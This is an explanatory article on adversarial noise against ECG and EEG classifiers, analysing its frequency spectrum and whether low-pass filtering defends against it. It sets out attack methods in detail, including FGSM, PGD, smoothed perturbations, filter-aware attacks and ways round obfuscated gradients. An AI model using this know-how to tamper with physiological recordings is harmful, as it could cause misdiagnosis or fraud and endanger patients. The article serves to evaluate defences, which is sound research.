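# Adversarial noise in physiological signals: its frequency spectrum and whether filtering defends against it

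## Physiological signals, frequency bands and adversarial noise

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's through electrodes on the scalp. Both signals are voltages that vary over time. Machine-learning models now sort these recordings into categories such as "normal rhythm" or "seizure", sometimes on devices where no doctor looks at the recording first. Adversarial noise, also called an adversarial perturbation, is a small change to a recording, computed to make a model give a wrong answer.

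Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer neural network that had won a 2017 public competition on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to stroke. The network labelled one recording as normal rhythm with 99% confidence. After the researchers added a fine, smooth perturbation, it labelled the same recording as atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence. They also made the network label a recording of atrial fibrillation as normal, which is probably the more dangerous mistake, since the patient may go untreated. Across the test set, the attack changed 74% of the diagnoses that the network had got right.

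Doctors were much harder to fool. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and, on average, assigned both recordings to the same diagnostic class in 246.5 pairs. When asked to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *ECGadv* (2019), which describes a separate attack on an ECG classifier, reports that cardiologists gave every altered recording the same label as its original, though the test used only 12 originals.

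Whether an adversarial perturbation is detectable in a recording's frequency spectrum depends on which frequencies the perturbation and the heart or brain signal occupy. So does whether a filter can remove it without also removing the information needed for diagnosis.

### Spectra and filters

A digital recorder measures the voltage at regular intervals. The sampling rate, $f_s$, is the number of measurements per second. Frequency, in hertz (Hz), is the number of cycles a wave completes per second. The Fourier transform takes a recording apart into sine waves of different frequencies. For a recording of $N$ samples $x[0], \dots, x[N-1]$ it computes

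$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

where each $k$ stands for a wave of frequency $k f_s/N$. The size of $X[k]$ gives the strength of that wave and its angle gives the wave's timing, or phase. The spacing between neighbouring frequencies is one divided by the length of the recording, so ten seconds of ECG can separate waves 0.1 Hz apart.

Power spectral density (PSD) describes how a signal's power is distributed over frequency. The simplest estimate is $|X[k]|^2/(f_s N)$, which analysts usually average over several shorter segments of the signal because a single estimate has high variance. The PSD discards phase, so two recordings can have the same PSD but quite different waveforms, and a test that uses only the PSD can't distinguish them.

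The sampling rate limits which frequencies a digital recording can represent. *A revised glossary of terms most commonly used by clinical electroencephalographers* (Kane, Acharya and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual rule that the rate must be at least twice the highest frequency present, and adds that accurate work needs more. Below that rate, fast waves appear as slower ones, an error known as aliasing. The same limit applies to an attacker, so noise added to a file with 300 samples per second cannot contain frequencies above 150 Hz.

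A filter multiplies the amplitude of each frequency by a gain, usually between 0 and 1. A low-pass filter keeps frequencies below a cutoff and weakens those above it, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. A band-pass filter keeps the range between two cutoffs, called the passband. A notch filter removes one narrow range and leaves the rest. None of these filters has a perfectly sharp edge. The cutoff is usually defined as the frequency at which the filter halves the power, so a wave at the cutoff keeps about 71% of its amplitude. A wave slightly beyond the cutoff still partly gets through.

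Filters can also shift different frequencies in time by different amounts, which changes the shape of a trace even where the gain is 1. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a statement from the main American heart associations, describes one way to cancel these shifts by running the filter forwards and then backwards over the stored recording. Continuous monitoring cannot do this without a delay.

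### The ECG and the EEG by frequency

Each heartbeat produces a sequence of waves named by letters. The sizes and durations in the table come from the review *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*. The frequency ranges for the three waves come from *Ultra-High-Frequency ECG in Cardiac Pacing and Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* (Nguyên, Rijks and colleagues, 2024).

| Part of the ECG | What the heart is doing | Size and duration | Rough frequency range |
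|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | The upper chambers (atria) activate | 0.1–0.2 mV, 60–80 ms | 5–30 Hz |
| QRS complex | The lower chambers (ventricles) activate | about 1 mV, 80–120 ms | 5–50 Hz |
| ST segment | The ventricles stay activated | nearly flat, 100–120 ms | the lowest frequencies |
| T wave | The ventricles recover | 0.1–0.3 mV, 120–160 ms | 0–10 Hz |

These ranges are approximate and differ between sources. For the P wave, *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods* gives an upper limit of 5 Hz, while *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification* gives 10–15 Hz. A short pulse has no sharp upper frequency limit because its power falls off gradually, so authors choose different cutoffs.

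Sources agree more closely on the broad picture. Kligfield and colleagues put the fundamental frequency of the QRS complex, the main rate at which it swings, at about 10 Hz and that of the T wave at 1–2 Hz, with most of the diagnostic information in adults below 100 Hz. The heart rate sets the bottom of the range, and it is rarely as low as 30 beats per minute, or 0.5 Hz. Nguyên and colleagues cite an older analysis of 17 healthy people and eight patients in which frequencies above 90 Hz contributed less than 2% of the QRS amplitude. High frequencies can still be informative. Infants' QRS complexes often have important components as high as 250 Hz, and researchers have linked components above 150 Hz to scarring and poor blood supply in the heart muscle.

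EEG has no repeating beat, so clinicians divide its spectrum into bands. The band limits below come from *Resting-state EEG associated with clinical measures to predict upper limb motor recovery*, and the states associated with each band come from *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*.

| EEG band | Range | Typical association |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | Deep sleep |
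| Theta | 4–8 Hz | Drowsiness |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | Relaxed wakefulness |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | Focused attention |
| Gamma | 30–60 Hz | Still under debate |

The limits of the frequency bands are conventions. Kane and colleagues' glossary first started the beta band at 14 Hz, which left a gap above alpha. Their *Corrigendum* (2019) closed the gap by starting beta just above 13 Hz. *Functional analysis within latent states* uses 7–14 Hz for alpha and warns that the bands do not match functionally distinct kinds of brain activity. "Noise in the beta band" may therefore refer to different frequencies in different papers on attacks.

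EEG is also far weaker than ECG. The alpha rhythm in adults mostly stays below 50 microvolts, about a twentieth of the height of a typical QRS complex. A 10-microvolt perturbation that is small relative to an ECG would therefore be large relative to an EEG.

### Ordinary interference

Recorders already filter their signals to reduce noise from the body and the building. Breathing and movement make the whole ECG trace drift up and down. This drift, called baseline wander, lies mostly at very low frequencies, and a high-pass filter reduces it. Muscles produce voltages across a wide range of higher frequencies, and a low-pass filter weakens the upper part of that range. Mains electricity adds a hum at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country, which notch filters are typically used to reduce. EEG picks up the same kinds of noise, as well as eye blinks and stray voltage from the heart.

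All of this interference at least partly overlaps the signal in frequency. Muscle noise overlaps the QRS complex, and 50 Hz is within the range that Kligfield and colleagues count as diagnostic. They note that a filter passing only 1–30 Hz produces a stable, mostly clean ECG that is too distorted for diagnosis.

Engineers already use the spectrum to detect ordinary noise. One index in *SQI Quality Evaluation Mechanism of Single-Lead ECG Signal* is the ratio of power at 5 to 15 Hz, where most of the QRS complex lies, to power at 5 to 40 Hz. At heart rates of 60 to 130 beats per minute, a value between 0.5 and 0.8 indicates a good recording. Muscle noise adds power at higher frequencies, which lowers the index. A similar test could detect adversarial noise only if that noise also changed the balance of power between bands.

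### The size of a perturbation

Studies often state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

Here $P_x$ is the average of the squared signal and $P_\delta$ is the average of the squared perturbation. A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation relative to the signal. At 25 dB the power ratio is $10^{2.5}$, or about 316 to 1. Amplitude scales with the square root of power, so the perturbation's root-mean-square (RMS) voltage is about one eighteenth of the signal's. For an ECG with an RMS voltage of 0.2 mV, that is about 11 microvolts.

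The SNR is an average over the whole recording, which is a little misleading for an ECG because the QRS complex holds most of the power. *SQI Quality Evaluation Mechanism of Single-Lead ECG Signal* puts the QRS complex at about 99% of the signal's energy. That looks high, since treating the three waves as having the same shape and taking middling values from the ECG table above gives a share nearer 93%. Either way, the P and T waves together hold only 1–7% of the power. A perturbation at 25 dB has 0.3% of the signal's power, or between a twentieth and a third of the power in those two waves. The SNR also doesn't describe frequency, so a perturbation at 25 dB could be weak noise across the whole spectrum or a single slow wave underneath the T waves.

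### How an attacker computes it

Ordinary noise can mislead doctors and models too, as *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* points out. What makes adversarial noise so much more effective for its size is its direction. During training, a model has a loss $L$, a number that grows as its output $f(x)$ gets further from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each sample of the recording, how fast the loss would rise if the voltage at that sample went up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every sample by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

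$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

To a first approximation, FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Thirty seconds of ECG at 300 samples per second is 9,000 samples, and the changes to all 9,000 raise the loss. With random noise of equal size, roughly half the changes would raise the loss and half would lower it, so most of the effect would cancel. Since FGSM changes each sample by exactly $\epsilon$ (wherever the gradient is not zero), the power of the perturbation is $\epsilon^2$. In the 0.2 mV example, an attack at 25 dB has an $\epsilon$ of about 11 microvolts.

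The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many short steps of size $\alpha$ and computing the gradient afresh each time:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\delta_i + \alpha \operatorname{sign} g_i\right)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation after $i$ steps, starting from $\delta_0 = 0$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the altered recording $x + \delta_i$. The clip operation pulls back any sample that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes PGD as the most common algorithm for attacks with this kind of limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for one particular wrong label.

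The sign function can make neighbouring samples jump in opposite directions. Han and colleagues found that ordinary PGD left square-wave artefacts on ECGs, and two specialists picked out 95% of those recordings. Their own method, smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), also uses PGD but smooths the perturbation during the optimisation.

FGSM and PGD both need the full recording before they can start, so they can't be used to tamper with a live signal. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is one fixed $\delta$, computed in advance, for which $f(x+\delta) \neq y$ on most recordings $x$. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in physiological computing* (2022) describes universal perturbations that worked against three neural networks in three kinds of brain-computer interface (a system that turns EEG into commands). Shorter versions on fewer channels also worked, though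 less well, and the attacker could add them without knowing when a trial began.

The same survey describes a cruder attack on spelling devices. In these devices, each letter flickers at its own rate, and the user's EEG follows the rate of the letter they look at. An attacker who added a square wave at another letter's frequency could make the device type that letter almost every time. The perturbation's main frequency is exactly where the useful signal is, so a filter that removed it would disable the speller.

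### Who might attack, and where

FGSM and PGD as written above are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and see the model's outputs. They can still train a substitute model on those outputs and attack that, since perturbations that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. White-box tests assume more access to the model, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

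Han and colleagues mention people who alter ECG recordings to influence insurance claims or bias a clinical trial, as well as attacks on pacemakers and defibrillators. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in physiological computing* adds that an attack on an implanted defibrillator's algorithm could cause needless shocks or withhold a necessary one, and that an attack on a drowsiness monitor could make a sleepy driver look alert. Neither work documents an actual case of these harms.

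Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that Han and colleagues thought their attack would be difficult to repeat on data from a real device. That seems fair for a stranger attacking someone's watch, who would first need access to its data. It is less reassuring about insurance fraud, because the person with a motive may already have access to the ECG file.

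A filter can only remove adversarial noise that enters the signal before the filter. Ono et al. (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, built a signal generator that injects the perturbation into the ECG sensor's readings. Noise that enters at the electrodes passes through any filters the recorder then applies. An attacker can also intervene later. Researchers have intercepted and altered the Bluetooth traffic of a consumer EEG headset, and Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, list device firmware, the supply chain, cloud servers and the model itself as other points of attack. The first published attack on EEG classifiers added its noise between the signal processing and the model, so earlier filters could not remove it.

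Even when the noise is filtered, the result depends on whether the attacker planned for the filter. Write $F$ for the defender's filter. In a filter-unaware attack, the attacker looks for the $\delta$ that maximises $L(f(x+\delta), y)$, and the researchers then test it on $f(F(x+\delta))$. In a filter-aware attack, the attacker either maximises $L(f(F(x+\delta)), y)$ or keeps $\delta$ inside the passband. The first version takes little extra work, because the usual filters consist of multiplications and additions, so the gradient can be computed through them. The second requires only the filter's cutoffs, which are often in the manual for a commercial recorder.

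## What a filter can remove in theory

How much adversarial noise a low-pass filter removes depends on how the noise's power is distributed across frequencies. For FGSM and PGD, the sign function partly determines this distribution, regardless of the model or patient.

### Square edges and their harmonics

An FGSM perturbation jumps between two levels, $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Suppose the gradient of the loss happens to be a smooth 10 Hz sine wave. Its sign is a 10 Hz square wave, with a vertical edge wherever the sine crosses zero. A square wave of frequency $f$ is a sum of sine waves at odd multiples of $f$, called harmonics:

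$$s(t) = \frac{4\epsilon}{\pi}\left(\sin 2\pi f t + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 6\pi f t + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 10\pi f t + \dots\right)$$

The wave has total power $\epsilon^2$, and each odd harmonic $k$ carries a fraction $8/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of it. That puts 81% of the power at 10 Hz, 9% at 30 Hz, 3% at 50 Hz and the remaining 7% at higher frequencies. The gradient had no power above 10 Hz, so the sign function moved 19% of the power to higher frequencies.

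Despite the perturbation's sharp edges, an ideal low-pass filter at 40 Hz removes only about 10% of its power. The filter rounds the corners but lets the 10 Hz and 30 Hz waves through, and these carry the other 90%.

Suppose instead that the gradient changes sign at random from one sample to the next. Its sign has a flat spectrum from zero to half the sampling rate, which is 250 Hz for a recording with 500 samples per second. The same filter keeps only 40/250, or 16%, of the power. Both perturbations have the same $\epsilon$ and SNR, but they differ in how long the gradient keeps one sign.

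The sign function also gives tiny gradients the same weight as large ones. Where the model's output barely depends on the recording, the gradient is near zero, and small fluctuations around zero become jumps of $2\epsilon$. These jumps add a lot of high-frequency power but contribute little to the attack, so a filter that removes them may clean up the trace without doing much to correct the diagnosis. PGD adds up many sign steps, so its samples can end up between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, but neighbouring samples that reach the same limit form a flat stretch. These flat stretches are consistent with the square-wave artefacts that Han and colleagues saw on ECGs.

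An attacker can avoid the edges by limiting the total energy of the perturbation instead of its size at each sample. The best small step is then a scaled copy of the gradient, which adds no new frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) describe this difference for images in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*. When they restricted the gradient to a chosen band, the sign step still introduced higher frequencies, while perturbations with an energy limit stayed in the band.

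### A linear classifier behind a filter

The share of a perturbation's power that gets through a filter is not the share of its effect that gets through. The simplest model that shows this is a linear classifier, which multiplies each sample by a weight, adds the results and reads the label from the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $w \cdot \delta$. The attacker has a fixed energy budget, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so $\epsilon$ limits the whole perturbation rather than each sample. Let $P$ be an ideal filter, which leaves every frequency in the passband unchanged and removes the rest. Filtering the perturbation has the same effect on the score as filtering the weights, so $w \cdot P\delta = Pw \cdot \delta$. Let $\rho = \lVert Pw\rVert^2 / \lVert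 w\rVert^2$ be the share of the squared weights that lies in the passband.

With no filter, the best perturbation is parallel to $w$ and changes the score by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. If the defender then adds the filter, this filter-unaware attack has the effect

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert w\rVert}\, w \cdot Pw = \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert Pw\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert} = \rho\,\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

A filter-aware attacker spends nothing outside the passband. They make $\delta$ parallel to $Pw$ instead, and the effect is

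$$\epsilon\lVert Pw\rVert = \sqrt{\rho}\,\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

If 30% of a linear classifier's squared weights lie in the passband, the filter-unaware attack keeps 30% of its effect and the filter-aware attack keeps 55%, the square root of 0.3. To regain full effect, the filter-unaware attack needs a perturbation 3.3 times as large (10.5 dB), and the filter-aware attack needs one 1.8 times as large (5.2 dB). Because squaring a ratio doubles its decibels, a filter-unaware test of any linear classifier overstates the filter's protection against an attacker who knows about it by exactly a factor of two in decibels.

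Even the lower figure may overstate the filter's protection, because the filter also changes the heartbeat signal. The attacker must now change the sign of the score $w \cdot Px + b$, which can be closer to zero than the original score if the filter has removed useful features. If the score is half as far from zero and the attack has 55% of its former effect, the attacker needs slightly less noise than without the filter.

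Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) prove the general form of this result in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. When a perturbation can use only some directions, the size of the smallest one that brings a linear classifier to its decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the size of the part of $w$ in those directions. For an energy limit, the size of that part of $w$ is $\lVert Pw\rVert$.

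To test whether real networks behave like this, they also ran PGD against three image classifiers, the largest a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), and confined each attack to a randomly chosen set of directions. Under an energy limit, success depended on $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d/n$ is the share of directions open to the attacker. The square-root relationship from the toy model therefore also held for deep networks, at least for random directions. The success rate dropped significantly only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the directions, while a 40 Hz filter on a 500 Hz recording leaves 16%.

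Engineers, however, choose a passband to cover the signal, not at random. A trained model probably puts a disproportionate share of its weight there, which would help the attacker. Godfrey and colleagues also found that an attack's success under a per-sample limit depends on $\epsilon d/n$, without the square root. That rule doesn't carry over to filters because it assumes that the attacker can change only some of the samples, while noise confined to a frequency band can still change all of them.

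### Retraining on filtered recordings

The value of $\rho$ depends on the model, and training can change it. A defender who filters every recording will usually also retrain the model on filtered data, because a model trained on unfiltered recordings may lose accuracy on filtered ones.

Each training step of a linear classifier adds a multiple of the input to the weights. If every input is a filtered recording $Px$ and the weights start at zero, the weights contain only frequencies that the filter passes, so $Pw = w$ and $\rho = 1$. Therefore $w \cdot P\delta = w \cdot \delta$ for every perturbation $\delta$. The filter still removes the square edges from an FGSM attack, but the attack changes the score by exactly as much as it would without the filter.

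Retraining can still help because it changes $w$, and the noise needed to change a label depends on the score's distance from zero relative to $\lVert w\rVert$. The new model may be harder to attack if the old one relied on weak high-frequency features that were easy to overturn. But if it has lost good features, it may need larger weights on the remaining ones, which would make it easier to attack. The algebra doesn't determine which happens.

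Carlini and Wagner tested a similar projection on images of handwritten digits in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Their $P$ kept the leading principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between images, instead of the low frequencies. Keeping 25 of the 784 components made the perturbation needed to fool a small fully connected network nearly three times as large. But an undefended convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, was still harder to attack than the defended fully connected one. A convolutional network trained on projected images reached 99% accuracy but was no more robust than one trained on the originals.

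### Gradients through a filter

A defender might still hope that the filter gets in the way of computing the attack. For a linear filter $F$, the chain rule gives the gradient that the attacker needs:

$$\nabla_x L(f(Fx), y) = F^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y) \quad \text{at } z = Fx$$

$F^{\mathsf T}$ is the same filter run backwards in time, which is identical to the original if the filter causes no time shifts. Standard machine-learning software applies $F^{\mathsf T}$ automatically when it computes the gradient. The blocked frequencies are therefore already weakened in the gradient, and the attacker doesn't have to work out which ones to avoid.

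Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, reported that a small averaging filter restored the correct label for many attacked images. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test and found that blurring undid about 80% of attacks that only just crossed the decision boundary and were made without accounting for the blur. When they included the blur in the attack, they didn't need a larger perturbation. An averaging filter is a convolution with fixed weights, so blurring in effect added another convolutional layer to the network.

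Some preprocessing steps hide the gradient. Rounding each voltage to a whole number of units, for example, gives a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this an obfuscated gradient. It can come from steps with no usable slope, from randomness or from very long chains of computation, and it makes an attack fail without making the model more robust.

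An attacker can get around a step with no usable gradient because most such steps return something close to their input. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output, but computes the gradient as if the step returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many iterations. If the step is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

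Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the model on attacked examples. One of the broken defences was a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression, which is meant to discard fine detail. The original evaluation had reported over 60% accuracy under attack for the best of these transformations, but the new attack reduced this to 0% at the smallest perturbation originally considered.

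They also list results that should make a reader suspicious of a reported defence. A single-step attack such as FGSM should not beat PGD, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Larger perturbations should succeed more often, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed. If a filtering experiment breaks any of these rules, the most likely explanation is a weak attack.

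The broader recommendation is to test every defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. For a filter, that means a filter-aware attack. Filter-unaware tests are still useful because some attackers will reuse noise computed for another system and know nothing about the recorder. However, defenders can rarely choose which kind of attacker they face.

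### When noise shows in a spectrum

Whether noise stands out in a PSD depends on how strong it is compared with the clean signal at the same frequency. Take a hypothetical ECG, sampled at 500 Hz, with 0.1% of its power between 40 and 100 Hz. Add flat noise, such as the random signs described above, at an overall SNR of 25 dB. The noise has 0.32% of the signal's power, and 60/250 of it, or 24%, falls in that band. So the SNR within the band is

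$$10\log_{10}\frac{0.001}{0.24 \times 0.00316} \approx 1.2\ \text{dB}$$

The noise is almost as strong as the signal there and raises the power in the band by 76%. Below 40 Hz, the SNR is about 33 dB, and the same noise raises the power by 0.05%, too little to notice.

The shape of the noise's spectrum strongly affects how much of it a filter can remove. All three perturbations below have an overall SNR of 25 dB, and the figures assume that the noise is uncorrelated with the ECG.

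| Perturbation | Power left after an ideal 40 Hz low-pass filter | Rise in power at 40–100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Random sign at each sample | 16% | 76% |
| 10 Hz square wave | 90% | 19% |
| 10 Hz sine wave | 100% | None |

A low-pass filter easily removes noise that is easy to see above 40 Hz, but the noise it lets through barely shows in that band. A spectral test on the upper band therefore tends to miss the same attacks as the filter, which makes each a poor backup for the other.

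The table gives the total power in a band, not how that power is distributed within it. In a fine-grained spectrum, a perfectly regular square wave would show narrow spikes at 50, 70 and 90 Hz, and the sine wave would show one at 10 Hz. A real gradient is unlikely to repeat so regularly, so its power would spread out between those frequencies.

Even a 76% rise may be too small to detect, because clean recordings differ from one another. A tense patient's muscle noise could easily double the power between 40 and 100 Hz without any attack. To be detectable, the adversarial rise must exceed this natural variation, and measuring that variation requires recordings from many people. Measurement error is a smaller problem. A ten-second recording has 600 separate frequencies in this band, and if they vary independently, their total power is accurate to about 4%.

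### The high-frequency claim in image research

This arithmetic doesn't show which frequencies a trained network relies on. The belief that adversarial noise is inherently high-frequency comes largely from research on images, where a low frequency is a broad patch of light or dark and a high frequency is fine grain. Small perturbations look like grain, and blurring often undid the early attacks. This explains why people expect filters to work, but image frequencies are spatial and can't be converted to hertz.

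Ziyadinov and Tereshonok (2023) still defend the idea in *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks partly on blurred images, then blurred the attacked test images before classifying them. Across 2,646 experiments with different attack and blur strengths, a moderate blur recovered much of the lost accuracy. As the blur increased, similarity to the unblurred original fell faster for the FGSM noise than for the photographs. This comparison is essentially the filter-unaware calculation, and their attack formula contains no filter. They concede that the method won't work well against low-frequency attacks.

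In *LPF-Defense*, Naderi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2023) similarly report that most perturbations to three-dimensional scans occur at medium and high frequencies. Their measure divides the change at each frequency by the strength of the clean data there. Clean shapes usually have little high-frequency content, so even a flat perturbation would score highest at high frequencies, just as flat noise stands out in the upper band of an ECG. The result is good evidence that the noise is visible at high frequencies, but weaker evidence that the attack depends on them.

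Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested whether adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. They ran the PGD attack against classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For a normally trained network, the perturbations had roughly equal power at all frequencies. They looked high-frequency only by comparison with the photographs, which have most of their power at low frequencies. After adversarial training, successful perturbations were mostly low-frequency, much like the photographs.

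Yin and colleagues then added waves of one frequency at a time, without using gradients. The normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. They inferred that an attacker could easily find errors by searching the low frequencies, so removing high frequencies shouldn't protect a model in the worst case. Training with a low-pass filter in front of the network also cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 96.3% to 92.4%. It made the network better at handling blur and random noise, but worse at handling fog and changes in contrast.

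Guo and colleagues designed the first attacks aimed at low frequencies, and Sharma and colleagues showed that such attacks often succeeded even against defended networks. Maiya and colleagues later attacked networks one frequency at a time across the whole spectrum. High-frequency attacks worked best on normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, but normally trained networks for ImageNet and a reduced version of it were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. The pattern held for a second network design and for resized images, so the researchers attributed it to the data. Their training experiments were consistent with this explanation. Randomly deleting 90% of the lowest-frequency content during training reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet.

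Maiya and colleagues also argue that restoring an attacked image's label by blurring it doesn't establish that the attack was in the high frequencies. The matching test would be to remove the low frequencies and see whether the label stays wrong. But the low frequencies also carry much of the information about what the picture shows, so the network might fail for that reason alone. An ECG would have the same problem, since a filter that removed everything below 40 Hz would also remove most of the heartbeat.

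Later papers have mostly complicated the data-based explanation. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the perturbations' frequencies also depend on the model. When a network relied more on low frequencies, the perturbations against it shifted toward low frequencies too. This matches the linear case, where the best perturbation is parallel to $w$. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured a network's sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of its input gradient, which for a linear classifier is the spectrum of $w$. They found that this sensitivity varied with the dataset, the training method and the network design.

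The frequencies a filter should remove may depend on the network's design. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, while attacks on transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other, work mainly through low and middle ones. It also found that accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell as the filter let through more high frequencies. This suggests that a given attack has a best cutoff, which could differ for another attack.

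The most recent work gives little support to the idea that attacks depend on a single frequency band. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks on models that handle both images and text succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones, on 400 samples. *Frame the adversary* (2026) questions choosing a high or low band by hand and proposes a more systematic way of selecting the components to attack. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, found that large, visible attacks such as printed patches had unusually high amplitudes in several bands at once, so a defence that cleaned only the highest band would probably leave much of the attack in place.

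For ECG and EEG, the image studies are most useful as a warning against assuming which attack frequencies work best. The most effective frequencies differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though both consist of ordinary photographs. A ten-second voltage trace differs from either dataset much more than they differ from each other.

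## Measured spectra of attacks on ECG and EEG models

Very few researchers have published the frequency spectrum of an attack on an ECG or EEG model. More often, researchers restrict the noise to a chosen frequency band, so its spectrum mainly confirms that the restriction worked. These studies are better evidence of which frequencies an attacker can use than of which frequencies unrestricted adversarial noise contains.

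### Smoothing the noise on an ECG

Han and colleagues reported the best-known ECG attack without a measured spectrum. They found the square waves that PGD produces by looking at the traces, and their preprint shows one as an example. *Nature Medicine* published the work the following year as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020).

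In SAP, the attacker adjusts an underlying signal $\theta$ and adds only a smoothed copy of it to the recording $x$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \theta * K(s_i, \sigma_i)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, which here replaces each sample with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. $K(s, \sigma)$ is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of $s$ weights that add up to 1. A larger $\sigma$ makes the bell flatter. The five kernels span 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples, with $\sigma$ set to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10.

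Han and colleagues first ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting $\theta$. They then ran 40 steps on $\theta$, computing each gradient through the kernels. The sign function still puts sharp edges into $\theta$ at every step, but the kernels smooth them before the noise is added to the ECG. This is essentially a filter-aware attack in which the filter acts only on the noise. No sample of $\theta$ could exceed 10 microvolts, and averaging can't raise the largest value, so the smoothed noise stays within that limit too.

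An average of five low-pass kernels is another low-pass filter. Its gain follows from the published kernels and the dataset's rate of 300 samples per second:

| Frequency | 5 Hz | 10 Hz | 15 Hz | 25 Hz | 50 Hz | 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude kept | 94% | 79% | 59% | 29% | 11% | 3% |

The smoothing halves the power at about 12 Hz. Even if $\theta$ had equal power at every frequency, only about 3% of the power in the smoothed noise would lie above 40 Hz. An ideal 40 Hz low-pass filter would therefore leave a SAP perturbation almost intact. These figures are calculated from the kernels, and a measured spectrum could differ somewhat because the spectrum of $\theta$ won't be flat.

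The data were 8,528 single-lead recordings from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, each about 9 to 60 seconds long, including 5,076 normal rhythms and 758 cases of atrial fibrillation. Han and colleagues held back 10% for testing, and the network classified 88% of the test recordings correctly before the attack. They tried to make the network label atrial fibrillation as "normal", and for every other class they accepted any wrong label. The 74% success rate covers all of these errors. Medical Xpress wrongly reported it as the share of normal recordings that the network mistook for atrial fibrillation.

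Smoothing made the noise much harder for the two specialists to spot. On the SAP recordings, the heart-rhythm specialist did slightly better than the other doctor (65% correct against 59%). The preprint gives no success rate for plain PGD on the same recordings, so it is unknown whether smoothing made the attack less successful.

The attack also doesn't depend on one exact waveform. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of a successful example by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 microvolts and smoothing the result. The network misclassified all of them, as well as recordings that joined the left half of one version to the right half of another. Of the test recordings they had attacked successfully, 87.6% still had a working attack after noise was added. Small random disturbances in a recorder are therefore unlikely to undo a smooth attack.

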